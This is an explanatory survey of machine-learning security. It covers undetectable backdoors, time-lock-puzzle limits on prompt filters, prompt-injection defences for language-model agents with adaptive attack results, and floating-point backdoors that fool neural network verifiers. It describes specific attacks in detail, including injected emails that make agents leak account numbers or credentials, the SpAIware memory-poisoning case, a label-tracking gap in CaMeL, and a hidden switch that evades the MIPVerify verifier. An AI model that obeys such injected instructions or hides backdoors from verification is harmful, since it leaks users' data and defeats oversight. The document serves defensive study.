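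An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control than these suppliers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted by poisoning to be detectable, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction.

Before this work, researchers had alternated between publishing ways to hide backdoors and ways to find them, as others had with attacks and defences for adversarial examples. The theorem settles that contest in the attacker's favour for the models it covers.

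### How robustness certificates survive

Goldwasser and colleagues also call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. If a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples but allowed an undetectable backdoor, there would be another classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient program could tell the two kinds of classifier apart.

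This is consistent with the certificates described earlier. Suppose an efficient and sound verifier could certify most inputs of the honest classifier at radius r. If every input of the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example within r, the verifier could not certify any of them. It could then be used to tell the two classifiers apart efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. So if a training method allows such a backdoor at radius r, no such verifier can certify many of the method's honest classifiers at that radius. Efficient verifiers do succeed on networks trained to be certifiable, so those training methods do not allow such a backdoor at the certified radius.

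A valid certificate also holds regardless of who supplied the network. If a bank verifies the parameters it received and gets a certificate for an application, no trigger within the certified radius can change the network's output for that application. A trigger that needs a larger change may still work.

The theorem is a bigger problem for tests that consist of failed attacks. The adversarially trained "teacher" networks described earlier withstood many attacks but received almost no certificates. For the kinds of model the theorem covers, either an honest network or a backdoored one could produce that result.

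### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The client could require the supplier to prove that it ran the training program correctly, with random numbers that the client provides or that several parties generate together. This requires much more computation from the supplier than ordinary training. It also assumes that the client knows which program to run, so it doesn't help a client who is paying for expertise. Training the delivered model a little further takes less computation and might disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive such training.

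Randomised smoothing is more promising, because its guarantee holds for any underlying classifier, including a malicious one. No trigger within the certified radius can change the averaged answer. But a supplier who knows the radius can build a backdoor with a larger trigger. If the client responds by adding more noise, the model may become useless on ordinary inputs.

In 2025, Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which removes backdoors by exploiting structure in the right answers. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose each input is a list of bits, and the right answer f(x) is 1 if an unknown subset of the bits in x contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The supplier's model is right on 99% of inputs but wrong on x, which a customer has paid to have misclassified. The defender never shows the model x.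 Instead, the defender picks a random list r, asks the model about r and about x ⊕ r, and uses the fact that

f(x) = f(r) ⊕ f(x ⊕ r).

Each of the two lists is completely random on its own, so the model is wrong about each only 1% of the time, and the combined answer is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new random lists and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely.

This works even if the supplier has unlimited computing power, because the supplier cannot aim a backdoor at lists the defender has not yet chosen. However, it depends on a known rule relating the right answers for different inputs, and no such rule relates the right answer for a photograph of a cat to those for two pictures of random static.

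### Filters that run much faster than the model

Developers often put a small filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles to prove a limit on such filters. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can unlock, but only after a set amount of computation.

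In the standard version, from 1996, the puzzle's maker multiplies two secret primes p and q to get N. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N. The final number unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers should be no faster than one. The solver is computing 2 to the power 2ᵗ, and the maker, who knows p and q, can do this faster by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

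If p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, then N = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately finds 2⁴ = 16. With primes of realistic size and a trillion squarings, the maker still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt contains an instruction locked in a time-lock puzzle. A filter could reject anything that looks like a puzzle, so the attacker hides the puzzle in the choice between equally innocent wordings, which requires a varied source. If the model can spend ten seconds on a prompt and the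 filter a tenth of a second, only the model can solve a puzzle that takes five seconds.

The theorem depends on this difference in speed, because a filter with enough time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider the difference realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and the developer would have to find a way to make it safe unless they already trusted it, in which case they could use it in place of the model.

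They also prove two results that hold even if the filter runs for longer than the model. First, if the model shares a secret key with the malicious user, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts. This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it applies to a model built to cooperate with the attacker. Second, every model has a counterpart of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. In this proof they choose what counts as harmful, and neither the filter nor the model can evaluate it directly.

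These results don't give an error rate for any deployed filter. The theorem shows that some model defeats every fast filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for hidden puzzles, open them and obey what they contain. A filter may work well for a model that doesn't do this. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards that use the model's internal workings. However, Nasr and colleagues' attacks on detectors showed that attackers don't need cryptography to defeat real filters.

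Ball and colleagues prove that no method of building fast filters works for every model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They argue that contrived weaknesses matter by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a good reason to take the result seriously, but one case doesn't show how often theoretical flaws become practical threats.

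### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

These results leave open whether some learning tasks are easier to defend than others. Głuch, Turan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study tasks that an efficient program can learn, where a task consists of a source of inputs and a right label for each. They prove that every such task has at least one of the following:

- **A watermark.** The owner of an accurate classifier can produce test inputs that look like ordinary data and expose a thief. Someone who has the stolen classifier and limited time gets many of them wrong, while someone who spent the time to train an independent model gets most of them right.
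- **An adversarial defence.** The defender has an accurate classifier and an alarm that stays silent on ordinary data. Any attacker with limited time either sets off the alarm or causes few errors.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can efficiently produce inputs that look like ordinary data and cause many errors for every defender with similar resources, whatever model the defender uses.

A watermark of this kind is a backdoor that the owner plants for a legitimate purpose, so a defence that makes backdoors harmless also destroys the watermark. The proof builds on this conflict. Głuch and colleagues set up a game between someone who sends difficult inputs and someone who must handle them. Each player's moves are all the programs they could run within a time limit. The number of programs is very large but finite, so the theory of such games guarantees that at least one player has a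 winning strategy.

"Few errors" is a fairly loose requirement. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary data, a defence can still meet the definition when an attacker raises the error rate to 7% without setting off the alarm.

Głuch and colleagues' example of a transferable attack uses homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Conversely, they prove that any task with a transferable attack supplies essential parts of an encryption system, so a task that is too simple for cryptography cannot have such an attack. In particular, every task with a bounded VC dimension has a defence. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. If the rules are straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3, because lines can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never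 do this for four.

Unlike a norm-ball certificate, a defence of this kind doesn't need a radius. The alarm has to catch any harmful set of inputs that an efficient attacker can find, however different they are from the originals. But the theorem shows only that one of the three exists, not which one applies to recognising photographs or how to build it. The alarm is also guaranteed to stay silent only on inputs from the same source as the training data, so an honest user with an unusual photograph might set it off.

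### How long the hard problems stay hard

A norm-ball certificate always remains true of its network, but a proof that relies on a problem being hard offers no protection once someone finds an efficient way to solve that problem. People now also use AI systems to look for such methods.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in old versions of RSA, a widely used system whose public key contains the product of two secret primes. DeepMind's AI agents found them under human guidance. As WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains, both concern 1024-bit keys, in which the product has just over 300 digits. Modern systems almost always use at least 2048 bits.

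One of the weaknesses concerns digital signatures. Many standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. Experts knew that padding makes forgery harder, but not how much it helps when the attacker can get data of their choice signed. DeepMind found that padding no longer helps once the attacker controls about half of the signed block.

The agents tested this in a simulation by repeating an attack that another group carried out in September. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that forging one signature took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380. Most of the gain came from better code, not a new way to break RSA. Factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, so the attacker can forge a signature with less than a thousandth of the computation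 needed to find the key. However, the attacker first needs about four billion signatures on chosen data. The attack doesn't apply if the signing device itself computes the message's hash, a short fingerprint.

If the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash, DeepMind estimates that its new method is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one, but it has not run the method at realistic sizes.

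The other weakness is that an attacker can do one large computation that helps factor every key of the same length. With DeepMind's method, each additional 1024-bit key would take about one-thirtieth of the computation needed by earlier methods of this type. Antipov adds that the shared computation takes about as much work as breaking one key, and that nobody has implemented the method yet.

These findings are another reason to stop using 1024-bit keys, which NIST had long since disallowed for new signatures. The findings don't break RSA-2048, although TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that a forgery technique published in September lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. The factoring record that month was an 896-bit number, which an Anthropic researcher factored with the help of the company's Claude model. Ivezic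 (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that RSA-2048 is still out of reach of conventional computers.

The theorems about backdoors and filters do not depend on 1024-bit RSA. Someone who factors the N in a time-lock puzzle can use the maker's shortcut, but there is no point in using half a million core-years to factor N if the puzzle would open in five seconds without it. A faster way to do the squarings would threaten the filter theorem more.

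The random-features backdoor depends on lattice problems, which also underlie some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain highly structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, notes that the work includes no faster attack for conventional computers and no attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that even on structured lattices, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The backdoor theorem relies on lattices in general, so the new algorithm does not invalidate it.

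Other cryptography has fared worse. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave no details, but wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Proofs that relied on that mathematics may be correct, but their assumption was less secure than people thought. Old messages are also at risk, because an eavesdropper may have stored them to decrypt later.

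Defenders can often respond to an attack by using longer keys or basing the scheme on a different hard problem, though this may have significant drawbacks. After one of its models weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, Anthropic found that doubling the key size would remove many of the scheme's attractions.

Hardness assumptions and heuristic defences are supported by the same kind of evidence. As the joint statement puts it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But thousands of systems can share one hardness assumption, so decades of failed attacks on it count in favour of all of them, while each new heuristic defence starts with almost no record of surviving attacks.

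Attackers who rely on computational hardness benefit from this too. A supplier can build the signature backdoor with any secure signature scheme, so breaking one scheme exposes only the models that use it. To rule out such backdoors, researchers would have to break every possible signature scheme, and defenders would lose those schemes as well.

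## Agents that read text written by an attacker

A language-model agent may read emails, web pages and files from strangers, and can often also send messages, move money or edit code. The theorem about fast filters and the attacks on real detectors both suggest that nobody will build a filter that makes this safe by catching every malicious instruction. Some researchers therefore now assume that the model may obey any instruction it reads, and prove limits on what the program around it will let it do.

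### Why no norm ball fits

A norm ball needs a centre. For an image classifier, the centre is the original picture, which the attacker may change only slightly. An email written entirely by an attacker has no original version to serve as the centre.

The distance between two texts is also a poor guide to whether they will make an agent do the same thing. "Pay Ann £50" and "Pay Dan £50" differ by two letters but send the money to different people, while an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways that share almost no words. The usual guarantee for images, that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, would not be useful for an agent that summarises emails, because the summary should change when the email does.

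Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the command before inserting the name, so that the database treats whatever the user typed as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* explains that this solution does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

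The adversary class for prompt injection has to include every possible text. A proof can still succeed if the surrounding program can enforce the property, as when it denies an email summariser permission to delete files.

### Monitors, labels and separate models

A runtime monitor is a program that allows or refuses the tool calls the model proposes. To be trustworthy, it must check every call, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

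Information-flow labels record where each value came from and who may see it. A value computed from two others gets the labels of both, so a reply based on Alice's private notes and a stranger's email is both secret and untrusted. The monitor can then stop the agent from sending secret values to outsiders, or from making a payment if an untrusted value determines who receives it.

A third method uses two models. One plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return answers. Simon Willison proposed this as the dual-LLM pattern. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues combined it with labels in CaMeL, a system they published in 2025. An injection can no longer add a tool call, but it can still corrupt an answer, for example by making the second model return the attacker's account number instead of the landlord's.

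In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the strongest attacker that such designs have to withstand is a model that always obeys the injection and tries every attack in a library, including flooding the user with requests for approval. The paper assumes that the monitor, its policy, the tools, the program that tracks labels and the channel through which the user approves actions are trustworthy.

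### Leaks that the task would allow anyway

Noninterference, the traditional property for keeping secrets, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on secret data. This is too strict for many useful agents. If Alice wants her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting, its replies violate noninterference because they reveal private information about her schedule.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a weaker property for agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. The framework, PlanTERS, compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. A leak consists of two runs in which the secrets differ, the attacker sends the same text, and the attacker sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets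 s and s′,

the real agent can leak the difference between s and s′ ⇒ the reference agent can too.

The idea comes from research on attacks such as Spectre. That research compared a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order.

In Dongol's simplest case, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it cannot leak the number this way, and the first agent is therefore not relatively secure.

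To stop the agent from leaking information to the attacker through web requests, the monitor withdraws the tool for fetching web pages as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still attempt a fetch, but the monitor refuses it, so no request reaches the attacker.

The meeting assistant passes the test without a fence because an attacker can get nothing from it that they couldn't also get from the reference agent. If the attacker's email says "send your calendar" instead of requesting a meeting, the model obeys, but an honest meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar. The assistant would fail if it also held a password reset code and an injection made it send the code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

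The definition is weaker than it looks because it lets the attacker send the reference agent a different email for each pair of secrets. For example, suppose an agent tells strangers whether they have guessed Alice's PIN, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. Given any two possible PINs, the attacker can learn which one is Alice's by guessing one of them to the reference agent. The real agent therefore counts as relatively secure, although it reveals in one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this agent, and the proofs about fences hold under that version too.

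### Approving a tool and approving a call

Fences don't help an agent that has to send something after reading untrusted text. One alternative is to ask the user for approval. In Dongol's example, the agent reads an email, the user, Alice, approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If her approval allows the next message whatever it contains, a prompt injection can make the model send private data first. The monitor then blocks the reply Alice approved, because the injected message has used up the approval.

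Approving the exact message is safer. Suppose Alice approves the reply "yes", the private data are either "yes" or "no", and the injection tells the model to send the private data just before the planned reply.

- If the private data are "no", the monitor refuses the injected message, and the planned "yes" goes out on time.
- If they are "yes", the injected message matches the approval and goes out one step early. The monitor then refuses the planned copy.

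An attacker who sees only the messages receives one "yes" in both cases and learns nothing, but one who also sees when each message is sent can tell the cases apart. Dongol proves that the agent is relatively secure against the first attacker but not the second, so whether the monitor is secure depends on whether the threat model lets the attacker see message timing.

For the weaker attacker, the definition compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads. It can therefore miss an injection that sends one message for one secret and none for another, even though a real recipient can count messages. The fence theorem avoids this problem because its proof matches every run of the real agent with a reference run that produces exactly the same messages.

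### The fence theorem

An agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees its messages if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem covers every plan and every kind of text that the model might take for an instruction. In outline, the proof is that the monitor refuses every injected call without any visible effect, the reference agent waits while this happens, and the two agents otherwise do the same things.

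The plan has to lock the sending tool before the agent first reads untrusted text. If the plan reads an email, then a secret, and only then locks the tool, the model can send the secret before the lock. Locking the tool between the two reads is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

There are several further conditions:

- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call.
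- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. What it sends may depend on secrets, but when it obeys may not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker cannot see refused calls.
- If the agent runs in an endless loop, the model cannot keep obeying for ever. Such a loop may get its tools back only when it starts a fresh session, with nothing left over from the untrusted text.

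The first condition matters most when injected instructions can change the agent's stored data. Suppose the plan sends the attacker's email back as a receipt. An injected program could replace the stored email with a secret without making any call, and the plan would then send the secret to the attacker. Running injected programs on a separate copy of the data prevents this, as long as the fence covers reading data as well as making calls.

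A real attack, SpAIware, shows why sessions have to be fresh. A web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and in later conversations the instruction made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker inside image addresses. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence fails if it treats this memory as part of a fresh session, but works if loading the memory counts as reading untrusted text.

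The theorem does not cover hijacking, in which an injection makes an agent act without leaking data, such as by paying a stranger. A fence that covered the payment tool would also refuse the payment, but Dongol does not prove that property. The theorem also excludes systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine the attacker runs. The largest exclusion is probably agents whose model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The theorem does not apply to them because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

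Dongol proves or refutes relative security for 25 small agents. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. Spotlighting, one of the twelve broken defences, marks untrusted text. It fails however the text is marked, because the attacker may choose a model that ignores the marks.

### A programming language that tracks every label

Labels allow more than a fence does, since a monitor can permit some messages and refuse others. But a program that tracks labels can easily miss something. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a gap in CaMeL, which updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to that variable. A program can exploit this as follows:

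1. Set two public variables, A and B, to true.
2. If the secret bank balance is above a threshold, set A to false.
3. If A is true, set B to false.
4. If B is true, send an email.

If the balance is high, step 2 makes A false and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in step 3, and B stays true and public, so the monitor allows the email. If the balance is low, B becomes false and the program sends no email. A recipient who gets the email can therefore infer that the balance is high.

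Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small language for writing agents, which closes such gaps. It labels every value, the conversation with the model, and the current position in the program. It stops a program that tries to change something public inside a branch that depends on a secret, much as it would have to at step 2.

The main theorem concerns an observer who may see only values with certain labels. It compares two starting points that differ only in data hidden from this observer. Because a language model's answers are random, each starting point gives a probability for every visible result. These probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs stop with an error or never finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a single set of probabilities, with a total of at most 1, that gives each visible result at least as high a probability as either starting point does.

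Suppose one secret gives "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with 0.3, while another gives 0.5 and 0.4. With either secret, one run in ten doesn't finish. The theorem allows this because the larger probability of "yes", 0.6, and the larger probability of "no", 0.4, add up to 1. It would rule out 0.7 and 0.2 for the first secret, because 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1. If every run finishes, both secrets must give the same probabilities. The observer can therefore learn something only if some runs don't finish, and the theorem limits how much.

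To prove this, Garby and colleagues define a second way to run any program, which replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as the observer can no longer see it. This version gives the same probabilities for both starting points, and it finishes at least as often as the real program.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent is running. It also guarantees that untrusted text can influence only results labelled untrusted. If the payment tool accepts only trusted values, an attacker cannot use an injection to choose who gets the money. PlanTERS does not provide such a guarantee.

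The interpreter, which runs the agent's program and calls the language model, is written in Lean, and Garby and colleagues prove their theorems about it. They believe it is the first program for running an agent to have machine-checked security theorems. A developer who writes an agent in LLMbda gets the guarantee without a new proof, but has to label the sources correctly and put checks in the tools.

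Some tasks need an exception. If Alice asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number comes from that file, so it is untrusted and the payment tool would refuse it. LLMbda lets a program endorse such a value, or relabel it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot be used to leak secrets, but it does let the attacker influence whatever depends on the endorsed value.

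### FIDES and Progent

FIDES and Progent, both from 2025, are closer to what a company might add to an existing agent. FIDES labels messages and tool results, and allows a sensitive call only if the decision to make it depends on trusted input. Progent checks each call's tool name and arguments against rules for the task, and can run as a separate layer without changes to the agent.

| System | What it checks | What it guarantees |
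|---|---|---|
| PlanTERS fence | Whether the agent has read untrusted text yet | Injections add no leak, for any fixed plan |
| LLMbda | Labels on every value and on the program's position | Hidden data affect visible results only through unfinished runs, for every program |
| FIDES | Labels on messages and tool results | Noninterference for one kind of agent loop, with a weaker form for secrets |
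| CaMeL | Labels on values in a program that the planner writes | No comparable theorem |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | Every call obeys the current rules |

FIDES's guarantee for secrets does not cover cases where a secret decides which branch the program takes. In Dongol's example, an agent asks the quarantined model a question about private notes, then sends the attacker a public 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Each message passes the label check, but combined with an injected answer, the messages reveal the notes one bit at a time.

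A language model writes Progent's rules and, in the default setting, may also loosen them after reading a tool's output. An attacker who controls that output can try to get the model to loosen the rules. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), avoids this by freezing permissions before the agent opens any file. A model proposes the permissions after seeing only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Each sub-agent gets only the permissions for its own step. If a poisoned test prints an official-looking note about replacing a signing key, the sub-agent that reads the note can run tests but cannot edit the key.

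### What tests have found

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent did well on fixed sets of attacks, but so did the twelve defences that adaptive attacks later broke. In June 2026, researchers at the security company LaunchSafe reported an adaptive test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation*. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. To get the rule-writing model to allow a malicious action, the researchers then disguised the action as a step the user had already authorised. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

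These tests are weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers. The agent used a small model with seven billion parameters. The researchers tested eight tasks in each of three settings, and in one setting no attack succeeded even without a defence. They tried only one adaptive attack, and they suspect that its polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey. They did not try an attack that used only permitted actions. LaunchSafe also sells security tools built on the same approach.

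Later tests are larger and less encouraging. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 defences with its own, which limits the risk an agent builds up over a whole task. The table gives its results for Progent and CaMeL on four benchmarks. "Tasks" is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Tasks: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
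|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 31.1% | 28.4% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 80.9% | 42.5% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.7% | 19.0% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 44.8% |

On DTap, where an automated attacker wrote the injections, both systems lowered the attack success rate only modestly. On AgentDyn, they stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the agents also completed almost none of their tasks, presumably because those tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

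Du and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks in DTap's telecoms setting. The strongest attack succeeded 64.5% of the time without a defence, 51.2% against Progent and 47.0% against CaMeL. They had designed these attacks to beat RATION and only replayed them against the other defences, so attacks designed to beat Progent or CaMeL might succeed more often.

Most of the adaptive attacks that beat RATION altered tool descriptions, which its threat model assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions cut the strongest attack's success rate against RATION from 12.0% to 1.2%. The researchers, who were testing rivals to their own method, made this correction only for RATION, so the figures for Progent and CaMeL may also include attacks that those systems' guarantees don't cover.

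*INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands, and found that neither adaptation measurably improved security. The paper limits this conclusion to its adaptations, and its version of CaMeL left out much of the original system. Even so, checking calls outside the model does not help much if the rules allow the call the attacker wants.

The designs with stronger guarantees did better, but their own developers ran the tests. Garby and colleagues ran an LLMbda agent against fixed attacks 1,296 times in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed those contents as trusted, so the theorem did not rule out the payment. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the plan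 would never have contained the action the attacker wanted, so separating the models was enough to stop the attack without labels.

CapScope let the injected action through in 3 of 75 runs, while other permission systems let it through in 33 to 47. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. Neither this test nor the one for LLMbda used attacks designed against the defence being tested.

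### The work that agents can no longer do

A monitor that refuses every call is secure under Dongol's definition, because the reference agent can't do anything either. Lost work therefore has to be measured separately, and it varies widely. In the LaunchSafe test, Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. According to its developers, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks without an attack, turning on its policies reduced completion from 66.7% to 37.5% with one model and from 70.8% to 37.5% with another.

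Their own agent completed 75% of the same tasks with the first of these models, but the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. Some of the lost tasks asked the agent to read a file and act on it. The two successful attacks worked the same way, and the labels alone can't distinguish Alice's real bill from a forged one.

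Asking the user to decide moves the problem to a person, who may be tricked or may get tired of reading requests and approve them all.

### Rules that someone has to write

Every proof in this section takes a policy as given. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, shows how detailed that policy may need to be. An error log from an automated test may reasonably determine which file a coding agent opens, but not whether a change has been approved or whether the agent may try again. The policy therefore classifies every field of every tool call, and the system refuses any call with an unclassified field. Someone must also write programs that check untrusted values before they fill a field, and programs that decide which code changes are acceptable. In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action, and the agent safely completed 231 of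 the tasks.

Labels can be wrong from the start. A user may paste text from a web page into a request, and the system then treats that text as trusted. Strangers can write in Alice's calendar if it accepts their invitations, even though it looks like her own data. In the deployed form of FIDES, unlabelled data count as trusted. The theorems still hold in these cases, but the system treats the attacker's text as if it were Alice's.

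### Harm without a forbidden action

An attacker may not need to break any rule. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) includes a test in which a project's guide for contributors tells a coding agent to attach an "environment fingerprint" to each status note. The fingerprint is the contents of a file of passwords and keys, which the agent is told to send to an address that the policy allows. A fence that blocks network access would stop this, and the agent could still write the note. But it would also stop an agent whose real task was to report to that address.

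An agent can also do harm by repeating an action it has permission to take. Du and colleagues describe an injected log entry that keeps prompting an agent to restart a service, and the repeated restarts keep the service offline. A monitor that checks each call separately would allow every restart, so RATION counts actions over the whole task.

Some attacks need no tool call. A stranger's email can make the agent tell Alice that an invoice is overdue, and Alice may then pay it herself. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from those it aims to defend against. Restricting the agent's actions would not prevent this one, because showing Alice a summary is the agent's job.

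## Differences between the proved model and the running program

The proofs about agents assume that the labels and rules are correct. Like every proof described so far, they also assume that the running program behaves like the one in the theorem, which is the fourth premise of the case for proofs. For neural networks this is usually not literally true, because most of the proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results.

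### What rounding does to a sum

The common 64-bit number format keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can store 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but not the next whole number. A computer that works out

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

from left to right therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and ends up with 0. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1.

The order in which exact numbers are added does not affect their sum, so a proof about exact numbers can ignore it. In a real network, each neuron may add hundreds or thousands of rounded products, and the order of addition, which depends on the software library and the chip, can change the result. The rounding errors are normally tiny. Errors that small can change a classifier's answer only if two scores almost tie, so an attacker has to create a near tie or make the errors larger.

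### Images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to create near ties between class scores. They took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed it until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the image in the norm ball that came closest to changing the network's answer. They made tiny random changes to that image, staying within the ball, until the running network gave a different answer.

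They tried this with 32 images of digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs on five standard programs for running a network, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from a program that gains speed by accepting larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary (for example, proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999) because nobody has shown that such a margin is large enough. An attacker who designs the network can also scale up its scores, which makes the errors larger too.

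The researchers also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust and none of the dimmed ones, so the looser bounds prevented false proofs in these borderline cases. But when the researchers could choose the network as well as the image, they obtained false proofs from CROWN too.

### Networks designed to fool a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, turned the sum above into a backdoor. They took a digit classifier trained for robustness with Wong and Kolter's method and added a switch that depends on the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. If someone brightens this pixel slightly, one neuron must sum 1 and two enormous numbers that cancel. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which turns the switch on and changes each answer to the next digit. The software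 inside the verifier MIPVerify combined the numbers differently and got 0, so it missed the switch.

For attacks of radius 0.1, the verifier reported the same 4.38% error rate as it had for the original network, but the correct rate was 100%.

The researchers found that a simple defence against this attack is to change every parameter at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but the enormous numbers no longer cancel. The switch is then either permanently off or large enough for the verifier to detect. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and note that hiding and detecting suspicious parameters could become its own arms race.

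In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks with a backdoor triggered by the environment in which the network runs, such as the order in which a machine adds numbers or the precision it uses, rather than by a special input. For example, a neuron that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another for the same image. Every sound verifier the researchers knew of would approve such a network, because the verifiers analyse a model of the calculation and not the machine that will perform it.

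### Whether a loose certificate absorbs the errors

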